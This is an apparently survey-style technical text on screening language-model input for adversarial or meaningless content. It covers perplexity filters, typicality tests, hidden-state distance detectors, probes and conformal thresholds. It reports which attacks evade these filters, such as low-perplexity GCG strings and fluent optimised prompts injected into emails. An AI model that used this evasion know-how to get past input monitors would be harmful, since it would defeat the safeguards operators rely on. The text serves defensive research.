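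Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested filters based on five chat models' own probabilities. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any harmful request without an added string. A filter that checked the whole message and one that checked ten-token windows both caught practically all the GCG strings. But on average, the whole-message filter also wrongly flagged 6.3% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set, and the windowed filter wrongly flagged 8.9%. The windowed filter's rate depended heavily on the model, ranging from 2.5% with ChatGLM to 16.2% with Guanaco.

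Jain and colleagues also changed the search to reward low perplexity as well as the desired reply. With a moderate reward, the strings almost always passed the whole-message filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. A larger reward made the attack ineffective. Ten-token strings did better than 20-token ones, with 52% succeeding as attacks and 32% passing the windowed filter. They concluded that evading the filter was hard with the search methods of the time. That conclusion was soon outdated because newer methods could produce readable strings.

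### Later tests and false alarms

Filters still work well on unreadable strings. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* examined 128 "fingerprints", strings that developers use to recognise copies of their models. These were produced by a GCG-based search, and perplexity under the small model Llama-3.2-1B separated them almost perfectly from real chatbot queries.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested a filter on emails with hidden instructions to send a user's passport number to an attacker. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the filter caught 75% of the unreadable instructions aimed at Gemini 1.5 Flash and 68.75% of those aimed at Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both figures are multiples of 1/16, so the test may have used only a few strings. The filter caught none of the readable instructions that two other search methods produced.

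A window of 20 tokens worked best of the sizes compared, catching 81% of unreadable instructions with no false alarms and 90.5% with a false alarm rate of 0.5%. The normal emails in the study were spam, which is mostly ordinary prose. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns that code, web addresses and mathematics could cause many more false alarms, and that no single threshold may suit every topic.

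Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, deliberately made detection harder. They collected 1,012 attacks, mostly from methods designed to produce fluent strings, and chose 1,012 normal prompts with similar perplexities. Half the normal prompts came from a collection of questions in many languages. On six open models, whole-message perplexity had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.51, because the prompts were chosen to match the attacks on that measure. Scoring windows of the message still reached 0.77 to 0.91 with the best window size for each model, so the attacks often contained an improbable passage even when their overall average was normal.

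Windows have a fixed size, which may not match the length of the strange passage. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* instead evaluates each token by its probability and its context. Alshaalan and Rodrigues keep a running total:

1. At each token of the message, calculate the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token.
2. Subtract the median entropy over the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the chatbot, and divide by a measure of its normal variation.
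3. Add the result to the running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Flag the message when the total reaches a threshold.

If the adjusted values are −1, 0.5, −1, 1, 1 and 1, the totals are 0, 0.5, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The total returns to 0 after the brief rise but keeps growing during the lasting one. This method reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. Most of the improvement came from the running total rather than from entropy. On LLaMA-2-7B, a running total of surprisal had an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.88 for entropy.

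False alarms remained frequent. At the threshold with the best F-measure on LLaMA-2-7B, 20% of the messages that the running total flagged were normal, compared with 34% to 45% for windows of various sizes. Attacks made up half of the test set, so these shares would be higher in real use, where attacks are rarer. The running total also lost its advantage over windows when the researchers set the threshold without examples of one type of attack and then tested on that type.

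Fluent text, whether harmful or nonsensical, passes perplexity filters because each of its tokens is a plausible continuation of those before it.

### Improbable text can be normal

High surprisal shows that a model failed to predict a text, which can happen for reasons unrelated to meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports that GPT-2 gives "This film is good" a perplexity of 137, "This film is bad" 237, and "This film is goodd" 1,045. The extra letter would be enough to get the sentence flagged under Alon and Kamfonas's threshold of 1,000.

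Some normal text is unpredictable by design. A *hash* is a string that software calculates from a file to identify it, often 64 random-looking digits with 16 possible values each. Unless a model has seen the hash before, it cannot predict these digits better than chance, however well it is trained, so its average surprisal is at least log 16, or 2.77 nats per digit. If the tokenizer splits the hash into pairs of digits, the average is at least 5.5 nats per token, compared with 4.10 for the natural prompts given to LLaMA-2. Yet hashes are common in collections of code, so a model may be very familiar with their general form.

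Text in a rare language can also get a high score. Such text may really be unlike most of the training data, but it is meaningful to anyone who speaks the language.

Repetition causes the opposite error. GCG usually starts from a string of 20 exclamation marks, and in Alon and Kamfonas's data, the requests that still ended with this string had perplexities below 18. A page of one repeated word would also score as very probable, because language models copy so well. A filter that looks only for high perplexity will never flag it, even though it is unlike normal writing.

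Generative image models make a similar error. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a model trained on the photographs in CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN than to photographs like those it was trained on. *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that likelihood can fail to identify unfamiliar inputs when they have many dimensions. Even if Nguyen and colleagues had been able to add a model of p(x) to their classifier in 2014, it might not have solved the problem of fooling images.

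### Typicality

A biased coin shows how an unusual input can be more probable than a normal one. Suppose a coin lands on heads 90% of the time and someone flips it 100 times. The most probable single sequence is 100 heads, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A particular sequence with 90 heads and 10 tails has a probability of 0.9⁹⁰ × 0.1¹⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is 3.5 billion times smaller.

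Even so, 100 heads would be a surprising result. Only one sequence has no tails, while about 17 trillion have exactly 10, and together those have a probability of 13%. The chance of getting between 5 and 15 tails is 94%. Sequences in this range are called *typical*. Each one is improbable, but together they account for nearly all results.

A *typicality test* checks whether a text's average surprisal is close to the usual value, and flags text that is either too predictable or too surprising.

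| Result of 100 flips | Average surprisal per flip | Perplexity filter | Typicality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 heads | 0.11 | Accepts | Flags |
| 90 heads, 10 tails | 0.33 | Accepts | Accepts |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | 1.20 | Flags | Flags |

The same effect appears in spaces with many dimensions. Suppose each point has 1,024 coordinates, drawn independently from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The density is highest at the centre, where every coordinate is 0. But the squares of the coordinates add up to about 1,024, so nearly all points lie about √1,024, or 32, from the centre. About 90% lie in a thin shell between 30.8 and 33.2 from the centre. Ganguly and colleagues found that 10,000 harmless instructions, each converted by a neural network into 1,024 numbers, formed a shell of this kind. An input near the centre would have a very high estimated density but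 be unlike every normal instruction.

A typicality test applied to language would flag the page with one repeated word. It would still flag hashes and rare languages if their surprisal differed enough from that of the texts used to set the normal range. It can also miss nonsense whose average surprisal is normal. If 7 of 20 tokens are random, with a surprisal of 11.56 each, and the other 13 are repetitions with a surprisal near 0, the average is 4.05, almost the same as for LLaMA-2's natural prompts. Similarly, a series of coin flips with 90 heads followed by 10 tails passes the test, although a person would find the order suspicious. Checking short windows separately would help in both cases, but their averages vary more, so the normal range would have to be wider.

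### Comparing the probabilities of two models

Another remedy is to compare the probabilities that two models assign to the same text. One model specialises in the kind of text the system should accept, and the other covers text in general. The score is the *log likelihood ratio*, which is the logarithm of the first model's probability minus the logarithm of the second's. The effects of features that make a text more or less probable under both models, such as repetition or a long code, largely cancel out.

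For language, the two models can be a base model and a version of it fine-tuned on the relevant domain. For example, a bank could fine-tune a model on its customers' requests. The invented figures below are average surprisals per token, so the base model's figure minus the fine-tuned model's is the log likelihood ratio per token.

| Text | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
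| Question about an account balance | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Payment query with a long reference code | 6.5 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| Question about the weather | 3.5 | 3.7 | −0.2 |
| Repeated exclamation marks | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Random tokens | 11.6 | 11.8 | −0.2 |

A rule that accepts an input only if the difference is above 1 makes the right decision in all five cases. A perplexity filter that uses the base model and a threshold of 6 would reject the payment query and accept the weather question and the exclamation marks.

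Ganguly and colleagues conclude that likelihood ratios and typicality tests reduce the problem of misleading likelihoods but still run into difficulty in high dimensions. They also criticise the comparison of base and fine-tuned models for the computation it needs and for assuming that the base model covers every kind of anomaly. This comparison also works best when the acceptable text is narrow. A bank's chatbot can treat a question about the weather as out of scope, but a general chatbot has to accept it, along with poems, legal questions and computer code. Fine-tuning on such a broad mixture may change the probabilities of particular topics very little.

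The comparison can fail on text that the base model doesn't cover, such as random tokens. Neither model has learned to predict them, so their surprisal may not be higher under the fine-tuned model. If the base model averaged 12.5 nats and the fine-tuned model 11.2, the difference would be 1.3 and the bank's system would accept the string. The bank could correct this error by also setting a perplexity threshold. With a vocabulary of 32,000, no model can average below 10.37 nats on random tokens, so the threshold could be set at an average surprisal of, say, 9 nats under the fine-tuned model. That limit would catch nearly all long random strings and still accept the payment query with its reference code.

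## Flagging input by its hidden states

A language model computes hidden states for a message before it writes the first word of a reply. A detector can flag the message if these states lie too far from those recorded for normal messages. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) describes the underlying assumption that normal data form compact regions in hidden space and unfamiliar inputs fall outside them. OpenMax applied a similar idea to a classifier's output scores, but hidden states also exist in models without fixed classes.

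### Measuring the distance

Plain distance from the average can be misleading, because the numbers in a hidden state vary by different amounts and often vary together. Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, and across normal messages both have a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they are usually both high or both low. Message A has the hidden state (2, 2) and message B has (1.5, −1.5). B is closer to the average, but normal messages almost never combine one high number with one low number like this.

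The *Mahalanobis distance* D takes this into account:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the hidden state, μ is the average hidden state over normal messages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For a hidden state (x, y) in this example, the formula becomes D² = (x² − 1.8xy + y²) / 0.19.

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
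| Hidden state | (2, 2) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Plain distance from the average | 2.83 | 2.12 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.05 | 6.71 |
| Normal messages at least as far away | 12% | 1 in 6 billion |

*The last row assumes that the normal messages follow a two-dimensional bell curve.*

The correction can matter just as much with real text. Ganguly and colleagues converted 10,000 safe texts and 2,000 toxic ones into vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Plain distance from the average safe text separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.733. Using the Mahalanobis distance instead raised the AUROC to 0.944.

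A single average works badly if normal messages form separate groups. If banking requests cluster around (−5, 0) and travel requests around (5, 0), the average is (0, 0). A message at that point has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, although no normal message is near it. A *nearest-neighbour* detector avoids this error by measuring the distance to, say, the tenth-closest stored example. It makes no assumption about the shape of the normal region, but it has to store the examples and search them for each new message.

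The *relative Mahalanobis distance* is a text's D² from the normal texts minus its D² from a broad background collection, such as general web pages. A text with a D² of 1,000 from the normal texts and 1,060 from the background has a relative distance of −60, so it fits the normal texts better. As with the comparison of two models' probabilities, the subtraction largely cancels the effect of features that make a text unusual relative to both collections.

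### Summaries and translations

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) were the first to carefully test these distances on models that generate text. They fine-tuned one model to summarise BBC articles and trained another to translate English into French. They averaged the final-layer hidden states over all the tokens of each input to get a single vector, and did the same for each output.

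They compared the distances with the perplexity of the model's own output, which measures how confident the model is in the wording of its reply. The filters in the previous section measure how improbable the input is.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Other news | Reddit stories | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.851 |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.995 |
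| Input, nearest neighbour | 0.887 | 0.743 | 0.944 | 0.955 |
| Input, relative Mahalanobis | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Input, trained classifier | 0.997 | 0.959 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Output, relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

*AUROC for telling these texts from BBC articles, from Ren and colleagues.*

Perplexity did worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model was usually more confident in its summaries of them than in those of BBC articles. It commonly failed by summarising a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A model can give a stock sentence like this a high probability even when it has nothing to do with the article.

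Perplexity was also weak on translation, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.66 on nine test sets. The relative distance of the input reached 0.80 to 0.97 on eight of them, but only 0.39 on the ninth, which was legal text. Nearly half of the distinct words in the legal texts also appeared in the training data, the highest share of any test set, so these texts may not have been very different from the training data.

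The trained classifier in the table learned to tell the hidden states of BBC articles from those of web pages. Its strong results may not hold for gibberish because, like an ordinary image classifier, it accepts anything on the BBC side of its flat boundary, however far from any BBC article. Ren and colleagues show that the relative Mahalanobis distance reduces to the same kind of classifier if the two covariance matrices are equal. The plain Mahalanobis distance did worse on readable text, but it grows in every direction away from the mean, so it is safer against input that resembles neither collection.

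### What an average hides

Averaging a text's token vectors can remove the information needed to detect that the text is strange. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *AP-OOD* with two-token texts. In normal texts, one token's vector is near (1, 1) and the other's is near (−1, −1). In strange texts, the vectors are near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both kinds of text have an average near (0, 0), so no measure of distance between averages can separate them.

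Their method replaces the plain average with *attention pooling*, a weighted average that concentrates on particular tokens:

1. Take the dot product of each token's vector with a learned vector w.
2. Multiply the dot products by a constant, β, and use softmax to turn them into weights that add up to one.
3. Calculate the weighted average of the dot products.
4. Subtract the value that the same procedure gives for all the normal training texts pooled together, and square the difference.
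5. Repeat this for many learned vectors and add up the squares.

In the two-token example with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the dot products for a normal text are 2 and −2. Their weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the weighted average is 1.93. For a strange text, both dot products are 0, and so is their average. The strange text therefore gets a squared distance of 1.93², or 3.7, while the normal text gets 0. If β is 0, every token has the same weight, and with enough learned vectors the method reduces to the Mahalanobis distance between plain averages.

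Hofmann and colleagues trained the vectors on 100,000 normal texts, without changing the language model, and repeated most of the earlier summarisation and translation tests. They set each threshold to accept 95% of normal texts and wrongly flag the other 5%.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail articles | Summarisation, average of four test sets | Translation, average of eight test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
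| Perplexity of the output | 77.8% | 63.2% | 77.1% |
| Input, Mahalanobis | 92.2% | 39.7% | 80.5% |
| Input, nearest neighbour | 99.4% | 60.6% | 80.3% |
| Input, AP-OOD | 12.9% | 4.7% | 75.3% |

*Share of unfamiliar texts that the detector missed, from Hofmann and colleagues.*

Attention pooling greatly improved detection for summarisation but still missed three quarters of the unfamiliar sentences in translation. Many of those sentences came from news, like much of the training data, and a single sentence contains less evidence of its origin than an article does. The researchers also used web text as examples of unfamiliar input when they chose β and the number of vectors, which helped the method.

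The two studies got opposite results for perplexity in translation. On texts about information technology, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.34 in the 2022 experiments and 0.91 in the 2026 ones, although both translators had the same basic design and training collection. One difference is that Ren and colleagues trained their translator for 2 million steps, while Hofmann and colleagues trained theirs for 100,000. Whatever the cause, a translator's confidence in its wording can either rise or fall on unfamiliar input.

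A simpler alternative to averaging is to score each token position separately and keep the largest distance, as *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does for models that control robots. Like a windowed perplexity filter, this prevents a long normal passage from hiding a short strange one.

### Modelling only normal prompts

Ganguly and colleagues built a detector, T3, that learns what acceptable prompts look like, without needing harmful examples, and flags departures from them. T3 processes each prompt with three separate *sentence encoders*, networks that turn a text into a single vector. It can work with any chatbot because it doesn't use the chatbot's own hidden states.

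For each encoder, T3 draws a ball around every reference prompt, just large enough to contain that prompt's nearest neighbours in the reference set. It checks whether the new prompt falls inside any of these balls and counts how many. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, just large enough to contain its nearest neighbours among the other prompts under test, then checks whether any reference prompts fall inside it and counts them. This gives four numbers per encoder, or twelve across the three encoders. A statistical model fitted to the same twelve numbers for safe prompts turns the new prompt's numbers into a score.

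Ganguly and colleagues describe their main measure as the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. However, their numbers fit the share of harmful prompts missed when the detector accepts 95% of safe ones, which would make the false alarm rate 5% throughout. On OR-Bench, a benchmark with 1,500 safe and 600 harmful test prompts, two versions of T3 scored 22.17% and 25.17%. These scores match 133 and 151 out of 600, but no whole number out of 1,500 rounds to either percentage.

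| Harmful text | T3 | PolyGuard | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive posts (OffensEval) | 2.0% | 53.2% | 96.5% |
| Harmful requests (AdvBench) | 17.3% | 66.5% | 99.8% |
| Harmful requests (JailbreakBench) | 45.4% | 72.0% | 96.3% |
| Harmful requests (BeaverTails) | 87.6% | 72.7% | 99.7% |

*Share missed at a false alarm rate of 5%, from Ganguly and colleagues. PolyGuard is a model trained to recognise harmful text.*

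The Mahalanobis distance had worked well in the earlier comparison of safe and toxic texts, but on AdvBench its AUROC was 0.27, meaning the harmful requests were usually closer to normal text than the safe ones. This may be because many harmful requests are short, plain instructions, much like the average instruction.

T3 also relies on the other prompts in the test. Without the two features that use them, it missed 21% to 35% of harmful prompts on four benchmarks, compared with 0.1% to 1.6% with all four features. These two features could be much less useful against an isolated random string. If one arrives among thousands of normal messages, its nearest neighbours are normal messages far away, so its ball is large and probably contains reference prompts, as a normal message's ball does. If a hundred similar strings arrive together, they are one another's neighbours, so their balls are small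 and probably contain no reference prompts. A benchmark with hundreds of similar harmful prompts resembles the second case.

The results across languages have a similar weakness. One version of T3, which the researchers say was trained only on English data, detected toxic prompts in 14 languages with an AUROC of 0.977 to 0.982 in each. But the only non-English test prompts they list are harmful. If the safe prompts were in English, a detector that flagged everything in Japanese would score just as well. The figures therefore do not show that T3 would let a harmless Japanese message through.

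### Evidence on unreadable input

All of these tests used readable text from another source, on another topic or with a harmful purpose, and none included random tokens, word salad or optimised gibberish. The closest to unreadable text was a set of noisy Reddit comments in Ren and colleagues' translation tests. The relative distance of the input detected these comments with an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.633 for the perplexity of the translation.

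The most direct evidence is still Cherepanova and Zou's plot, in which random tokens, optimised gibberish and natural prompts formed separate clusters. But none of these studies measured how often a hidden-state detector would catch random strings, or how often it would wrongly flag the code, foreign languages and misspellings that real users send.

### Which layer to use

The choice of layer determines which kinds of nonsense can be detected. A detector that averages the token embeddings, before any layer has processed them, cannot tell a sentence from a shuffled version with the same tokens, because both have the same average. Later layers combine information from different positions, so their hidden states can depend on word order.

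The last layer's hidden states are used to predict the next token, so a strange message and a normal one may look similar there if the replies to both would start with the same word. The final normalisation also removes differences in the vectors' length, which may be a sign of unfamiliar input, so a detector may work better if it uses the vectors from before that step.

Researchers choose different layers. Ren and colleagues used the last one. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a safety filter that looks for new kinds of attack, averages the tokens' hidden states at the second-to-last layer and flags a prompt that is far from both its safe and its unsafe training examples. *TrajGuard* (2026) selects eight layers using jailbreak prompts, which try to make a chatbot ignore its safety training. It keeps these prompts out of its test set, so the test is fair, but the layers that best reveal jailbreaks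 may not be the best for detecting gibberish.

### Which texts count as normal

For a model that summarises BBC articles, the normal texts are BBC articles. Choosing normal texts for a general chatbot is much harder. Hofmann and colleagues point out that developers often keep their training data secret, that the data cover so much that unfamiliar examples are hard to find, and that a model is trained in several stages on different data. It is unclear which stage should define normal input.

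They also ran a small test that shows the difficulty. Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, was trained on the Pile, a broad collection of web pages, books, code and scientific papers. The detectors had to distinguish text in this collection from company reports, medical records, articles about long COVID and posts from Twitter and 4chan.

| Score for the input | Average AUROC | AUROC on 4chan posts |
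|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.776 | 0.651 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.678 | 0.353 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.653 | 0.393 |
| AP-OOD | 0.867 | 0.880 |

*From Hofmann and colleagues.*

The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.884 in the summarisation tests, where the normal texts were much more alike. A varied reference collection widens the region that counts as normal. With the varied collection used here, the simple distances did worse than perplexity, and only attention pooling (AP-OOD) did better. Even AP-OOD missed 56% of the unfamiliar texts at a false alarm rate of 5%.

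Developers can avoid the problem by defining normal input as what users typically send, regardless of what the model was trained on. T3 does this, and reached an AUROC of roughly 0.90 with about 1,000 safe prompts. But such a detector may flag Base64 or a rare language that the model handles well, because the reference prompts contain none. The reference set must also exclude what the detector is supposed to catch. When Ganguly and colleagues used a set of "safe" replies that contained profanity, every method they tried scored about 0.5.

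The choice of background collection for the relative distance seems to matter less. Ren and colleagues replaced one large web collection with another in the translation tests. The AUROC on one set of news sentences changed from 0.80 to 0.83, and the results on most other sets also changed little.

The reference set must also be large, because the Mahalanobis formula requires an invertible covariance matrix. If the vectors have 1,024 numbers, getting an invertible matrix takes more than 1,024 texts, and estimating it reliably takes many more. Larger models usually have longer vectors, so they need larger reference sets.

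### Distant input that the model handles well

A distant hidden state shows that an input is unusual, but the model may still process it correctly. In Ren and colleagues' translation tests, the relative distance separated news sentences from 2014 from the normal test sentences with an AUROC of 0.80. But the model translated the 2014 sentences about as well. Those translations scored higher on BLEURT, a learned measure of quality (0.731 versus 0.674), and slightly lower on BLEU, which counts phrases shared with a human translation (39.8 versus 41.8). A filter that rejected the distant sentences would have blocked many good translations.

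For summaries, distance was a better guide to quality. Crowd workers rated summaries of BBC articles about 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for CNN and Daily Mail articles, 2.3 for Reddit stories and 1.9 for chat dialogues. Across all four sets, the input's relative distance had a rank correlation of 0.34 with quality, compared with 0.30 for the summary's perplexity. Among the BBC articles alone, the correlation was 0.26 for perplexity and 0.02 for distance. Distance therefore helped to identify the kinds of text that the model summarised badly, but not the bad summaries within a familiar kind of text.

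Ren and colleagues combined perplexity with the relative distance of the output by ranking every text on each measure and adding the ranks. This raised the correlation to 0.42 across all four sets and kept it at 0.25 for BBC articles. The combined score can be computed only after the summary is finished, so it can be used to withhold a bad summary from the user but not to stop the model from processing the input.

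## Screening input before a model acts on it

Suppose a shop uses a language model that can read emails, look up orders and issue refunds. If the model assigns a meaning to a garbled email, someone can correct a mistaken reply, but the shop may never recover the money from a mistaken refund. A screen therefore has to finish before the model's first consequential action, though it can run while the model is still processing the message or starting its reply.

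### Where the checks can run

| Stage | Possible check | Extra cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | Characters per token, or a list of known under-trained tokens | Almost none | Random tokens that are long, and fluent nonsense |
| Embedding | Distance of the average embedding from normal messages | One comparison of vectors | Scrambled word order |
| Reading the prompt | Surprisal of each token | Several per cent of the reading cost | Fluent nonsense, repetition |
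| Reading the prompt | Distance or small classifier on hidden states | Almost none for a simple classifier | Input that resembles the reference texts |
| First words of the reply | Whether the model asks for clarification | A few generated tokens | Confidently invented meanings |

The tokenizer check works because unfamiliar strings break into short tokens. In an example from *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025), a 613-character English passage takes 128 tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer. After a cipher shifts every letter three places, the passage takes 294 tokens, so the average falls from 4.8 characters per token to 2.1. Thresholds between 2.7 and 2.9 characters per token separated about 20,000 English prompts from encoded versions with at least 99.7% overall accuracy for all four tokenizers tested.

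However, encoded text has a meaning, and truly random tokens would probably pass the screen. For example, the string "ucht Vel playground }^{- otally 1990" averages six characters per token if each piece is a single token.

Surprisal takes more computation because a chatbot normally computes next-token scores only at the end of the prompt, while a perplexity filter needs them at every position. In a model with 8 billion parameters, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000, the final multiplication uses 524 million weights. Repeating it for every token adds roughly 7% to the computation needed to read the prompt.

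A *probe*, a small classifier that takes hidden states as input, avoids most of this cost because the model has already computed those states. Google DeepMind uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report that the best probes were about as accurate as a separate language model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. They also tested a *cascade*, in which the probe decides clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The cascade did better than Flash alone and cost about a fiftieth as much. These results show that such a screen is practical, but they concern misuse, so they don't show how well it would catch gibberish.

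A separate gibberish classifier is slower. The documentation for Protect AI's *Gibberish Scanner* gives an average latency of 92 milliseconds for an input of length 248 on an ordinary cloud server. A large language model could also screen the input, but it might double the running cost, and it can fail silently. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, limited three reasoning models to 16 tokens each, and none produced a valid safety score in 100 attempts because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. If the software replaces a missing score with a default, an unfinished check can look like a pass.

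The first words of a reply can help detect meaningless input because the model has processed the whole message before writing them. If a reply begins "It looks like your message got scrambled", software can let the model finish that sentence, then end the reply and block any tool calls. This would also cut off runaway replies that begin sensibly, but it would not catch replies that invent a decoding of the message.

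### Text returned by tools

Web pages, files, database records and error messages enter the model's context alongside the user's words and can influence its next action. A tool might return a damaged PDF or an image file read as text, so the screen should check each result before the model receives it.

Normal tool output contains many more hashes, log entries and pieces of code than normal conversation, so each tool may need its own perplexity threshold.

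A filter is more likely to raise a false alarm when it checks longer texts or more of them. Suppose it checks windows of ten tokens and wrongly flags one normal window in 10,000. A document of 10,000 tokens has 1,000 windows, so if errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 9.5%. Similarly, an assistant might read 50 texts to complete one task. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per text, 4.9% of tasks would include at least one false alarm. With a rate of 5% per text, 92% of tasks would.

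Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that one common probe design flagged too many harmless long inputs. They tested the probes only on prompts, so they did not measure how often a probe would wrongly flag tool output.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose one input in 10,000 is meaningless and a detector catches 95% of these. Out of a million inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 meaningless ones. Any of the other 999,900 that it flags are false alarms.

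| False alarm rate | Meaningless inputs flagged | Normal inputs flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Better detection barely helps. If the first detector caught all 100 meaningless inputs, 99.8% of its flags would still be wrong.

A second check, run only on the 50,090 inputs flagged in the first row, can help more. If it catches 95% of the meaningless inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the normal ones, about 90 correct flags and 500 false ones remain, so the share of correct flags rises to 15%. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because code and rare languages can mislead both.

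### What to do with a flag

At a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector flags 526 normal inputs for each meaningless one it catches. Blocking flagged inputs makes sense only if acting on one meaningless input does more than 526 times as much harm as refusing a normal one. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, that number falls to about 10.5.

Milder responses reduce the harm of each false alarm. Asking the user to restate the message takes a few seconds, and a person whose message arrived damaged can send it again. But someone who writes in a rare language may only be able to repeat the same words, so the system could accept the second attempt and answer it without using tools. When the strange text came from a tool, the system can fetch it again or report that it was unreadable.

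Withholding tools suits the shop well because the assistant can still reply. The shop can also block only some actions, such as refunds, and still let the assistant look up an order.

Passing cases to a person is expensive at high volumes. If a service handles a million inputs a day and each flag takes one minute to review, a 5% false alarm rate creates about 833 hours of work a day. At 0.1%, it creates about 17 hours. Reviewing only flagged messages that would lead to an irreversible action could reduce the work much further.

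### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

*Conformal* methods choose a threshold with a guaranteed false alarm rate, whatever the distribution of the scores. The operator first collects n normal messages and runs the detector on them. A new message gets a *p-value*:

p = (1 + number of collected messages that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

With 999 collected messages, a new message that scores below exactly four of them has a p-value of 5/1,000, or 0.005. A normal message from the same source as the others is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of being in the top ten. A rule that flags messages with p-values up to 0.01 therefore flags at most 1% of normal ones on average.

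With n normal messages for calibration, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a false alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 messages. In one test in *ConfGuard* (2026), a study of a monitor for industrial maintenance, the monitor had only 50 calibration cases and never abstained. In the example with one meaningless input in 10,000, the false alarm rate must be about 0.0095% for half the flags to be correct. To guarantee that rate, an operator would need more than 10,500 normal messages.

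*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to phishing and spam detectors. With a target false alarm rate of 1% and 100 legitimate emails for calibration, one detector averaged 0.6%, but the standard deviation across samples was also 0.6 percentage points, so some samples gave rates above the target. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points.

They also matched the response to the p-value:

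| p-value | Response |
|---|---|
| Above 0.10 | Accept |
| Above 0.01, up to 0.10 | Review by an analyst |
| Above 0.005, up to 0.01 | Review by a specialist |
| Up to 0.005 | Automatic block that staff can reverse |

On average, at most 10% of legitimate emails get any response other than acceptance, and at most 0.5% get blocked. A chatbot with a million users a day could not have people review 10% of messages, but it could use the same scheme if it replaced human review with a request to restate the message.

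The guarantee does not cover how many bad inputs the detector catches. When Bista and colleagues used GPT-4o to score emails, it gave only ten different scores. The conformal threshold reduced false alarms from 1.5% to 0.1%, but detection also fell, from 88.7% to 56.4%. With so few scores, no threshold closer to the 1% target satisfied the guarantee.

A screen with several checks needs a further correction. If three detectors each have a 1% false alarm rate and any one can trigger a flag, the combined rate can reach 3%. Adding their scores is risky because a low score can cancel a high one. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing each with its own limit. For three checks and a 1% target, the limits are about 0.0018, 0.0036 and 0.0055, before a small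 safety margin. A message with p-values of 0.003, 0.0035 and 0.2 is flagged because 0.0035 is below the second limit, even though 0.003 is above the first.

With the safety margin and enough calibration data, this guarantee holds with a chosen high probability for the operator's own calibration set, not just on average over possible sets. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) uses the same procedure to detect wrong answers from language models. The procedure needs more data than a single check does. With three checks and a 1% target, no single check can trigger a flag by itself unless the operator has at least 549 normal messages.

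### When normal traffic changes

The argument about ranks fails if new normal messages differ from the collected ones. Bista and colleagues calibrated a detector for a 1% false alarm rate on legitimate emails from the company Enron, but the rate was 2.1% on legitimate emails from another collection. An operator can also create such a difference by discarding odd but valid messages, which sets the threshold too low and causes too many false alarms. Tamang and colleagues give a similar example, in which people building a handwriting dataset discard the most obscure characters.

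Software can detect such changes, but it has the same weakness. Leong tested a monitor that compares recent scores with a fixed reference sample. On varied production traffic, its false alarms rose 5.4-fold unless Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic.

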